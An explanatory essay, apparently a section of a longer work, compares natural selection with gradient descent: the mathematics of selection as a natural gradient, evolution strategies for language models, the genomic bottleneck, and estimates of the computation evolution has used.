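An ordinary gradient step depends on the units of measurement. Suppose fitness rises by 0.05 for each extra millimetre of beak, which is the same as 0.5 for each extra centimetre. With a step size of 1, a gradient step adds 0.05 mm if the beak is measured in millimetres, but 0.5 cm, a hundred times as much, if it is measured in centimetres. Multiplying the gradient by the trait's variance removes the discrepancy. A variance of 4 mm² is the same as 0.04 cm², so the step is 0.2 mm in either unit.

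Mathematicians call a step with this property a natural gradient step. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, derives it as the change that raises expected fitness most for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new populations. Hledík and colleagues use this divergence to measure genetic information. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, explain that Fisher's equation for the shares $p_i$ describes exactly such a step.

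If traits follow a normal distribution and the landscape is a smooth hill, selection even approximates Newton's method, which uses curvature to estimate how far away the top of the hill is. For a single trait with variance $V$, slope $g$ and curvature $C$, Otwinowski and LaMont's formula says that after selection for a time $t$ the mean has moved by

$$\frac{g}{1/(tV)+C}.$$

With a variance of 1, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, the top is 2 units away. The mean has moved 0.67 units towards it by $t=1$, 1.67 by $t=10$ and 1.96 by $t=100$.

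In practice, a finite population runs out of variation before it gets that far. Selection changes the proportions of existing types but adds no new ones, so prolonged selection leaves only copies of the best type present at the start. Otwinowski and LaMont find that an intermediate strength of selection gives the most information about the shape of the hill. A finite population also varies in a limited number of independent directions, at most 9,999 for ten thousand genomes, and selection alone can't move its average in any other.

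There may also be no single function that selection increases. When a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, the theorem for a finite number of types applies only if all the fitnesses are slopes of a single function. Types that beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors do not meet this condition, and their shares of the population can cycle forever.

### Small random mutations

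Mutation supplies the variants that selection needs, without regard to the gradient. But several results show that mutation followed by selection approaches gradient descent as the mutations become very small.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, add a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter of a neural network. They keep the mutant only if its loss $L$ is no higher than before. For very small $\sigma$, the average change per trial is

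$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|},$$

which is a step of length 0.4$\sigma$ straight down the gradient. In another version, the search sometimes accepts a worse mutant too, with a probability that falls as the loss rises. The average change is then proportional to the gradient itself, as in ordinary gradient descent.

They tested this on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 7,489 parameters, they averaged the parameters from 100 separate evolutionary runs and got almost the same network as gradient descent produced. Single runs scattered around the gradient-descent path. When they tested the version that accepts some worse mutants, single runs bore little resemblance to that path.

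With $d$ parameters, the formulas give a random movement of typically $\sigma\sqrt{d/2}$ per trial. For the network with 7,489 parameters, that is 61$\sigma$, compared with 0.4$\sigma$ of progress down the gradient. Progress grows in proportion to the number of trials, but random movement grows only with the square root of that number. If the slope stayed constant, progress would equal random movement after $\pi d$ trials, which is about 23,500 for this network and 3 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters. Averaging many runs removes the random movement, but evolution has only one run.

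Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic's *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* starts from a population genetics model in which mutations are rare and selection is strong, so each new variant spreads or dies out before the next appears. Their algorithm tries $N$ random changes to the same network and keeps the best. If the loss surface is smooth and its gradient is nonzero, the best change converges to the gradient step as $N$ goes to infinity and the step length goes to zero.

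A similar argument works with recombination. If fitness is fixed, mutations are tiny, and the population mixes completely, then each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own small effect. The average change then points up the fitness gradient.

### How much the equivalence means

One objection is that these results were inevitable. The mutations have no preferred direction, and the outcome of a very small step depends only on the slope of the landscape, so the average step has to follow the gradient. By this standard, almost any local search counts as gradient descent.

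The noise also differs. In training, two parameters that always need to change together do so in every batch, so their errors are correlated, whereas Whitelam and colleagues' scheme gives each parameter an independent random number. A real population can also split into separate species, while a training run has one current model. The results require tiny steps, but gradient descent is useful partly because it can take large ones.

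The analogy is defensible as a statement about direction, because the results show that mutation and selection move uphill on average rather than just wandering at random. But the results provide very little information about speed, and two methods with the same average direction can differ a billionfold in how many trials they need.

Grimmer has a different complaint about Whitelam and colleagues' result. Their rule for accepting mutants comes from the physics of heat, and he thinks biologists should not use thermal noise to model genetic drift. He starts instead with an asexual population in which each genome is a list of real numbers. Mutation adds random noise with variance $\mu^2$ to every number, and an individual's fitness does not depend on how common other genomes are. He then divides the population into lineages and follows one of them.

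If the lineage has a small variance $V_g$ in generation $g$, its mean climbs the gradient of log fitness, with $V_g$ as the step size, and also moves at random. To a first approximation, the variance of this random movement must be

$$W_g=\mu^2 I-(V_{g+1}-V_g),$$

where $I$ means that mutation adds the same variance in every direction. Suppose mutation adds a variance of 1 per generation. If the variance of the tracked lineage stays constant, its mean moves at random with a variance of 1. If the lineage's variance grows by 0.4, only 0.6 is left for random movement.

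How the population is divided is arbitrary, so a programmer can choose $V_g$ freely as long as the noise matches. Different choices give stochastic gradient descent, versions of Newton's method and natural gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, fits the framework only if its momentum term, which carries part of each step over into the next, is changed. Grimmer considers his framework broader than Kucharavy and colleagues', which yields only the basic form of gradient descent.

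His result means that a gradient-based optimiser with the right noise can simulate an evolving asexual population, but not that a population finds gradients as efficiently as a computer does. The equations describe a population large enough for chance effects to average out, and simulating the whole population requires many lineages, each weighted by its accumulated fitness.

### The price of having no gradient

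To see what blind search costs, suppose we move a distance $r$ from the current parameters in some direction. Near the starting point, the loss falls by about

$$rs-\tfrac12 r^2h,$$

where $s$ is the downward slope in that direction and $h$ is the curvature, which limits how far we can usefully go. The best distance is $s/h$, and the loss then falls by $s^2/2h$.

The slope of the loss is steepest along the gradient. In any other direction, it is smaller by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. The squared cosines for $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, and a random direction is equally likely to be any of them, so its squared cosine averages $1/d$. The slope in a random direction is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of the steepest slope. If the curvature is the same in every direction, a random step reduces the loss by an average of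 $1/d$ of the reduction from a gradient step, even if we choose the best distance and reverse any direction that leads uphill. It therefore takes about $d$ random steps to match one gradient step.

With a billion parameters, a typical random direction is at 89.998 degrees to the gradient, and matching one gradient step takes about a billion random trials. Backpropagation finds all billion slopes with roughly the computation of three forward passes, or ordinary runs of the network. It needs so little computation because it works backwards through the layers, using the slopes from each layer to compute those of the layer before. If a forward pass on the batch takes a second, a gradient step takes about three seconds, and blind search needs 32 years to match it.

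How much a larger population helps depends on how the results are used. If a population tries a million random changes and keeps only the best, that change's cosine is about 4.9 times the typical one, so the gain is about 24 times that of a single trial. Adding up all million changes, each weighted by how much it lowered the loss, gives about a million times the gain of a single trial, as long as there are far more parameters than trials. This resembles Barton's finding that a larger population helps sexual species far more than asexual ones.

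In MacKay's model of a genome with 10,000 positions, each either good or bad, a population with recombination, 2,000 births per generation and 1,000 survivors takes about 200 generations to make nearly every position good. That is roughly 40 births per position, and even with recombination the number of births required grows with the number of positions. A gradient would give the right direction for all 10,000 positions at once.

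Gradient descent searches far more effectively per evaluation than blind mutation and selection when the objective is smooth and has many parameters. The size of this advantage depends on whether all the dimensions matter, and experiments suggest that many don't.

### When small populations work

By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random direction has a one in 3,500 chance of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient when there are 10 parameters, and about a one in 10<sup>31</sup> chance when there are 100. They nonetheless trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits by trying 20 random changes per step and keeping the best. After 800 steps, it classified over 60% of the images correctly, against the 10% expected from guessing.

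That is much better than the dimension argument predicts. The best of 20 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.019 with the gradient. If the loss curved equally in all directions, 800 such steps would achieve only about a third of what one ideal gradient step does, and a single gradient step would not normally teach an untrained network to recognise most digits.

They attribute the result to the large number of directions that lower the loss. They computed gradient updates from different batches of four images and found that the most common angle between two updates was 80 degrees, so gradient steps themselves vary a lot. They infer that a random change need only resemble one of many useful updates.

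They also found that successful random changes were at right angles to each other, as random changes generally are, and concluded that combining them is probably undesirable. This conclusion is doubtful, because in 9,854 dimensions two changes can be almost perpendicular and still share a small component along the gradient. Adding them strengthens the shared component, while the rest partly cancels. For small steps, a weighted sum of 20 changes would have a cosine of about 0.045 with the gradient, more than twice that of the best single change.

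Evolution strategies use such weighted sums. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu, Yulu Gan and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to all the parameters of each copy and scored the copies on a task. They then changed the original model's parameters by the score-weighted average of the noise. On puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from a few given numbers, the method beat standard reinforcement learning.

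For a model with a billion parameters, 30 random directions give an update with a cosine of only about 0.00017 with the gradient. The likeliest explanation for the success is that few directions limit the size of the step. If curvature varies between directions, the $d$ in the dimension argument becomes an effective dimension, which is about

$$\frac{\text{sum of the curvatures in all } d \text{ directions}}{\text{curvature along the gradient}}.$$

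Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and each of the other billion has a curvature of a ten-millionth. The curvatures add up to 101, so if the gradient points along the sharply curved direction, the effective dimension is about 100. A random step can be much longer here, because most of it lies along directions in which the loss barely curves. If the gradient pointed along one of the nearly flat directions instead, a gradient step could be much longer too, and the effective dimension would still be about a billion. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning with random perturbations, under assumptions about the curvature of the loss.

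| Way of finding a step for a billion parameters | Approximate cost of matching one gradient step |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 3 forward passes |
| Random directions, equal curvature | a billion trials |
| Random directions, effective dimension of 100 | 100 trials |

Evolution strategies also had two advantages in the fine-tuning experiment that they would not have in pretraining from random weights. The model could already do arithmetic, so it may have needed only a small adjustment. And the comparison was with reinforcement learning, which also lacks an exact gradient of the score and has to estimate one from sampled answers. The result therefore does not show that evolution strategies can match backpropagation when there is a correction for every token.

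*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computing resources needed for large populations by building the noise for each table of weights from two much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic, with a population of more than 200,000. The contrast with 30 copies for fine-tuning fits the idea that a pretrained model has a low effective dimension for many tasks, though differences in method could also explain it.

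Nobody knows the effective dimension of biological fitness. If most genetic changes are nearly neutral, the dimension could be far below the roughly 200 million selected letters in the human genome, and mutation would be less wasteful than we would estimate by counting letters.

### What selection can do without a gradient

Backpropagation needs an objective with a useful slope. The share of puzzles a model solves doesn't have one, because a tiny change to one parameter usually changes no answers. Selection can still use that share, since it needs only a score. Kucharavy and colleagues hope to use selection to train "hard attention", in which a network picks which parts of its input to use instead of blending them all. Ordinary gradient descent can't train that choice because it has no slope.

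Mutation and selection can also carry a population across regions where fitness is flat. Grimmer describes a maze in which every corridor has the same fitness, any organism that mutates into a wall dies, and fitness is higher beyond the exit. Plain gradient descent would stay where it started because the slope inside a corridor is zero. A population spreads along the corridors by mutation until some of its members reach the exit. Engineers can add noise to gradient descent to cross flat regions too, but a single noisy run explores only one path at a time.

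A population can hold several different designs at once, so selection between them can happen later. Mutation can also add or rewire parts of the architecture, which a gradient step cannot do. Engineers make up for some of this by training several models and keeping the best, which adds a form of selection to gradient descent.

Recombination provides a better source of variants than mutation in some landscapes. Suppose that two traits have to match, so that fit individuals lie along a narrow ridge. As Otwinowski and LaMont explain, a random mutation is likely to fall off a ridge in a space with many dimensions. They propose a rule for combining two individuals $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a population with mean $\mu$:

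$$x'=\mu+\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the parents have trait values (3, 3) and (1, 1) and the mean is (2, 2), the offspring has (3.4, 3.4) and is still on the ridge. Taking one trait from each parent could give (3, 1), which is off the ridge. Genetic recombination is closer to this swapping. It works best when genes contribute independently to fitness, so the advantage of the rule that gives (3.4, 3.4) doesn't carry over to living things in general.

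Evolution does not always rely on blind changes either. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) simulates organisms that inherit a probability of choosing each type of behaviour. Their descendants shift these probabilities towards the types their own ancestors used. This works because successful types are over-represented among the ancestors of survivors. If type A leaves two offspring, type B leaves one and each starts with a probability of 50%, two-thirds of the offspring have a type A parent. If descendants repeatedly copy this proportion, their probability of choosing type A rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%.

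Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that this rule follows the fitness gradient without communication between individuals, and in their simulations it beat random changes. To use it, organisms would need to pass on a record of their ancestors' behaviour, for example through culture or chemical marks on DNA. Where they can, part of evolution is not blind, although the rule covers only inherited choices between types and not every letter of a genome.

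### Is gradient descent finer-grained?

People give several reasons, of varying quality, for calling gradient descent finer-grained than evolution. One is that a gradient acts on the weights that produce a model's behaviour, whereas selection acts on genes, which affect behaviour only through the growth of a body and a brain. This difference is real, because backpropagation traces the effect of every weight on the output, and no similar calculation connects a gene to an animal's number of offspring. But the calculation covers only the outputs on the training data, so precise control of those outputs does not guarantee equally precise control of what the model does on other inputs.

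Weights also vary continuously, while evolution chooses between separate gene variants, but this difference matters less than it seems. The share of a population with a variant can take almost any value, and a trait affected by thousands of genes varies almost smoothly. Whitelam and colleagues' mutations were continuous too, but their search was still inefficient because it was blind to the slopes.

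Training also gets feedback faster than evolution does in most animals. If a run of 350,000 steps takes three months, each step lasts about 22 seconds, compared with about 25 years for a human generation. But some bacteria divide every half-hour, which is faster than the feedback from a reinforcement-learning task that takes hours. A shorter cycle increases the improvement per year without changing the improvement per step.

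The best reason to think a trained model is more optimised is that training combines improvements more efficiently than evolution does. A gradient step adds up corrections from every example in a batch and applies the total to a single model. Corrections from different examples can conflict and partly cancel, but the part they have in common survives in the sum. In a sexual species, a child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so useful variants from many individuals take generations to come together.

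Engineers can also notice an unwanted behaviour and add training examples to discourage it within days, while an animal breeder might wait many generations for suitable variants. This advantage comes from the engineers' oversight, so they would keep it if they trained the model with evolution strategies.

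## Whether to compare a model with a genome, a brain or the biosphere

People usually compare a model's weights with a genome, because gradient descent changes weights and natural selection changes genomes. But most of them are thinking of an adult animal or person, whose brain has also been shaped by years of experience. A single organism is also a tiny part of what evolution has produced. The choice of comparison matters because a large model very probably holds more information than one human genome, while the comparison with a brain, or with all living things, is much harder to settle.

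### The weights and the genome

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman makes the fullest case for comparing a model's weights with the genome. Evolution slowly compresses the experience of countless ancestors into human DNA, and then each brain learns quickly from a single life. Language models also develop in two stages. Pretraining slowly compresses a huge amount of text into the weights, and the finished model can then pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Buckman matches pretraining with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. If he is right, we should expect pretraining to take several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads, because it also has to do what evolution did for us.

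In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) also describe training as a very fast form of evolution in an environment made of text. They use this idea to explain how models handle grammar so well without learning language as a child does.

Buckman admits that the match is imperfect. The largest models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and at the start of a conversation a model can do far more than a newborn baby. In-context learning also differs importantly from human learning. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, whereas someone who learns to ride a bicycle can still ride it next year.

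Karpathy takes a middle position. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. In his view, nobody knows how to rerun evolution, so engineers instead train models to imitate documents that people have put on the internet. He expects this to produce a different kind of intelligence from an animal's.

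Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, since a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for solving problems and learning in context. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

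If that is right, only part of the information in the weights has a counterpart in the genome. The weights also store millions of facts, such as the capital of Chad, that no genome could be expected to contain. The model would still hold more information than the genome, but partly because it does a different job. Nobody has measured how much of the information in the weights is facts and how much is procedures.

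### Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

Patel's objection partly rests on size, since the human genome is far too small to describe a brain connection by connection. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, works out by how much. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10<sup>14</sup> connections in all. Picking out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need

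$$10^{14}\times\log_2 10^{11}\approx 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per connection, or 10<sup>14</sup> bits, which is still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and their wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a table of which neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold 200 million. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing connections instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours"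 can specify a grid of any size, although a grid with only that rule could do little.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compact rules can also produce a network that does something useful. Their genome was a small network with about 2,000 parameters, which takes the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The larger network had about 600,000 connections and was used to recognise handwritten digits. Once they had trained the small network, the larger one classified 94% of new images correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a network trained in the usual way. A smaller genome, a thousandth of the size of the network it described, still gave 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, so their arrangement mattered.

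Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, obtained a similar result on memory tasks, such as telling whether the number of ones among the last 40 digits is odd or even. Their network consists of up to 39 copies of one module. With 39 copies of 80 neurons each, the network has about 243,000 connections between successive copies. A generator with three layers of 16 neurons learned to produce all these connections, using orders of magnitude fewer trained parameters than setting each connection directly.

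Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because a small genome has room only for general rules, which should carry over to new situations. The evidence for this is mixed. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. In another test, they trained genomes on photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats, then used those genomes to set the first two layers of a network for reading house numbers. This worked better than copying the same layers directly from a trained network. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster after that.

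The genome can supply at most 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> of the 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in a brain's wiring, and the rest must come from experience and from chance events during growth. The total therefore does not measure what evolution put there. But the experiments show that a few rules can specify a large number of useful connections, so a genome with a thousandth of a model's information could still contain much more than a thousandth of the design. Gradient descent found the rules in both experiments, so the experiments are evidence that such rules exist, but they provide little evidence of how easily mutation and selection could find them.

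### The weights and an adult brain

If a genome is a set of rules for building something that learns, its closest counterpart in AI may be the program that trains the model. Steven Byrnes proposes this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the training code, a lifetime of learning to the training run, an adult's way of thinking to the trained model, and evolution to the engineers who wrote the code. In this analogy, the counterpart of gradient descent is the brain's way of learning, and whether AI development beats evolution depends on whether engineers have written a better learning algorithm than evolution produced.

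Byrnes argues that this division of labour makes sense. An automated search has to try its candidates many times, so it works best for things that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but its basic principles are simple enough for people to work out. He concedes that GPT-3, an early large language model, is itself a learning algorithm in a sense, and that an automated search produced it. Buckman's analogy depends on this ability to learn, but Byrnes doubts that it is the right kind of learning for general intelligence.

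Karpathy's description of memory also fits the comparison with a brain. He compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text the model is reading to working memory. Patel tries to quantify this difference. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, he gets 0.07 bits in the weights for each token of training text and 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token the model is reading, which is 35 million times as much.

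The comparison is misleading because both figures are storage sizes. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits. The model computes the rest of the 320 kilobytes from the tokens and its own weights, so that data can't contain 35 million times as much outside information.

Storage size is an equally poor guide to what a brain has learned. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, cites a very loose estimate that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. He adds that each may be worth thousands of artificial ones, which would make the brain millions of times larger than GPT-3. He finds it more plausible that GPT-3 knows or does about a thousandth of what a brain does, which would mean that brains use their parameters very inefficiently. He also notes that brains can lose an entire hemisphere early in development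 and still work surprisingly well. To fill 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits with learned information by the age of 30, a person would have to learn almost 4 million bits every second. Much of the detail in the wiring is more likely to be random, like the exact order of heads and tails from a biased coin.

Pope makes the best-known attempt to compare the amount of learning with the amount of evolution. His essay, which also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is about whether an AI's abilities could suddenly race ahead of its training, as human abilities raced ahead of genetic change. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives

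$$2\times 20\times(3.16\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year})\approx 1.26\times10^{9},$$

or about 1.2 billion updates per person, as he puts it, for every round of natural selection. In most animals, he argues, almost all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

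Pope's rate of two updates a second is a guess, though he calls it conservative, and so is the fraction that culture preserves. If that fraction were one in a billion, culture would advance at about the same rate as genes. He also has to assume that an average update to one brain achieves at least as much as a generation of selection acting on a whole population. He thinks it probably achieves more, but different people's updates may overlap heavily, since everyone has to learn skills such as walking. Nobody knows how many bits a brain retains from each update. A 20-year-old would need to have retained about 800 bits per update to have learned as much as the 10<sup>12</sup> bits or so in a trillion-parameter model.

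Pope also understates how much other animals pass on, since the young of many species learn by copying their parents. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that he leaves out everything evolution contributed when he treats each human as a fresh system trained on new data. It also questions why a ratio of billions should matter, since a faster learner needs only to be better at the relevant tasks.

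These are good reasons to distrust the number, but Pope is right that evolution was not the only optimiser of humans. The bottleneck is evidence for this, because a genome cannot contain someone's vocabulary or the faces of their friends. In some other species, evolution did most of the optimising. Spiders hunt from birth, and Zador describes deer mice that were raised by foster mothers of a related species but still dug the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. He considers humans an outlier in how long they spend learning.

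### One model against all living things

Comparing a model with a single organism leaves out nearly everything that evolution has made. A human genome doesn't contain the instructions for photosynthesis, spider silk or bat sonar. Only a comparison with the whole biosphere includes them all. The table compares the amount of information on each side. It assumes that the learned content of a trillion-parameter model is about 10<sup>12</sup> bits.

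| Compared with | Information in bits | Which holds more |
|---|---|---|
| One human genome | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>, counting selected letters | very probably the model |
| One adult human brain | unknown; the wiring takes 10<sup>14</sup> to 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> to describe | unknown |
| All living species | 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>, depending on how much is unique to each species | unknown |

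Comparing a single training run with ten million species is arguably unfair. Including all the models that people have trained would be fairer, but it might not raise the total by much, because most large models are trained on much the same text. Species share genes too, but evolution has had far longer to make them different.

The best choice depends on the claim. The weak form of the claim is about processes, so it makes sense to compare what each process changes directly, which is weights for training and genomes for evolution. The strong form is about objects. A genome alone is not a living thing, just as a training program is not a chatbot, so the natural comparison for a trained model is an adult organism, with its genome and brain together. We have the worst numbers for this comparison. The biosphere is the best choice for judging which process has achieved more in total.

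### Inherited optimisation

A model is also partly a product of whichever of the three it is compared with. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the human brain as the product of nested optimisation loops. Evolution shapes the genome in the outer loop. In the inner loop, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. AI has a similar structure, with companies in place of evolution and next-token prediction in place of predictive coding. Both inner loops produce ways of thinking that need not resemble prediction or the outer loop's goal.

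But the two sets of loops are connected. Evolution produced the brains of the people who run the companies and of those who wrote the training text. Writers had seen glasses break, with eyes that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so a model trained on their text can predict that a glass dropped on a stone floor will break. Researchers also chose the architecture, the step size and which text to leave out. A model therefore starts with a great deal of inherited optimisation, meaning optimisation done by an earlier process whose products it uses.

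Natural selection also takes information from its surroundings, such as the temperature of the sea, but nothing had optimised the sea beforehand. Organisms do adapt to one another, but that adaptation is itself part of natural selection.

Two simple ways to deal with inheritance are to credit a process only with what it adds and to credit the product with its whole history. Suppose a company trains a model from random weights and lowers its loss from 11.8 to 1.8. A second company takes the finished model and lowers the loss to 1.7. If we count only what each company added, the first is far ahead, with an improvement of 10 against 0.1. If we count each model's whole history, the second company's model is ahead, with 10.1 against 10.

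The comparison of evolution with training reverses in the same way when we count the whole history of each product instead of only what each process added. Evolution had no earlier optimiser to draw on, so it added everything from the first cells to brains that can write. Training added the patterns it found in what those brains wrote. There is no common scale for the two achievements, but it is hard to see how training's could be the larger. The model's whole history, however, includes the evolution and education of the writers it learned from, the work of its engineers and its own training. Counted that way, it is more optimised than any of those writers, at least as they were when they wrote.

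If we count only what a process adds, the result depends on the starting point, just as rarity depends on the baseline. Human evolution since the split from chimpanzees appears to have added little compared with what it inherited. Training does not always depend on human examples, since AlphaZero gained almost all of its chess skill by playing against itself. No one knows how much of the information in a language model would remain after subtracting what the people who wrote its training text had already worked out.

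A worse problem with the whole-history rule is that it makes "most optimised" mean little more than "most recent". A shopping list that someone wrote this morning also has nearly four billion years of evolution behind it, followed by the invention of writing and several years of school. If a language model helped to write the list, the list's history also includes the model's training, so by this rule the list would be more optimised than the model.

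We could avoid this by counting only the inherited optimisation still present in the product. A shopping list would then score very low. The model would get credit for what it learned from the people who wrote its training text, but not for the evolution of the liver, beyond what biologists have written about it. This is a reasonable rule for judging objects, and in practice it means measuring how much useful information the weights contain, regardless of where it came from.

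A high score under that rule is weak evidence that training is powerful, though. The strong form of the claim is that a model is the most optimised object known *because* training is so much more powerful than evolution. To judge that explanation, we have to leave out what training inherited, but the model's best chance of coming first depends on including it. If we included it in the score and then credited the score to training, we would be using evolution's work as evidence that evolution is weak.

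## How much computation each process has used

If "more optimised" means that more search went into a product, we can compare the two processes by counting work, without a baseline or a definition of information. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. By this count, evolution has used about 200 trillion times as much computation as the largest known training run. That factor depends on how much of evolution counts as computation, and published estimates of the total differ by more than 20 powers of ten.

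### Operations in animal brains

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wanted to know how much computation it might take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she used evolution as one of her reference points. Her estimate covers all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\times 10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second}=10^{41}.$$

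The estimate covers about 600 million years, rounded down. The animals it includes are nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> are alive today. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so 10,000 operations per second is a little over one per connection.

Cotra chose worms because there are so many of them. Together they perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. Seven billion people, at 10<sup>15</sup> each, perform nearly as many (7 × 10<sup>24</sup>), but there were no people for most of the past 600 million years.

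Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had counted neurons instead. They assumed that each of the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, then multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10<sup>25</sup>. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models need a thousand to ten thousand times as many operations as the electrically realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons as units need a hundred to a thousand times fewer than the simple one.

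"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that a computer would need to perform 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. That is 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations in total. The low end looks like a mistake, because simulating the paper's 10<sup>25</sup> neurons for a billion years would take 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations even at one operation per neuron per second.

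With the simple neuron model, the total is 3 × 10<sup>44</sup>, about 3,000 times Cotra's. Cotra's total is lower because her worms have about 30 times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's animals, she assumes about 30 times fewer operations per neuron, and her period is three times shorter.

### Which activity to count

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects objections to Cotra's figure. Several critics say she leaves out the environment. Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, but anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate one.

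The computation needed to simulate the environment depends on the level of detail. Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as examples. Running the hardware for either throughout the period would add at most about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which is negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>. Another critic proposed simulating every atom, at one operation per atom per second, and calculated a total of 10<sup>60</sup> operations. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that rate is far too low.

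These figures estimate how much computation it would take to simulate evolution, so they aren't needed to compare past effort. A river flows downhill without performing the calculations needed to simulate it. Figures for a model's training run also leave out the computation it would take to simulate the people who wrote its training text.

A better objection is that most brain activity did not test anything. A worm's neurons fire throughout its life to make it crawl and feed, but natural selection responds only to how many offspring it leaves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a good test of an organism's abilities might take far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. They add that natural selection repeatedly tests mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of its power goes into contests between immune systems and parasites. An engineer who avoided such waste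 might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to narrow that range. In the other direction, Cotra acknowledges that she omits the computation done by DNA, which might exceed that done by neurons in very simple animals.

The total also depends on whose evolution we are measuring. Nematodes are not our ancestors, so their deaths did not help to select the human brain. Suppose that ten million of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain like a mouse's. If operations scale with the number of neurons, a mouse's brain performs about 10<sup>12</sup> per second, and the total over our evolution is 10<sup>35</sup>. That is a million times less than Cotra's figure, even though it overestimates the computation done by our earliest ancestors' brains.

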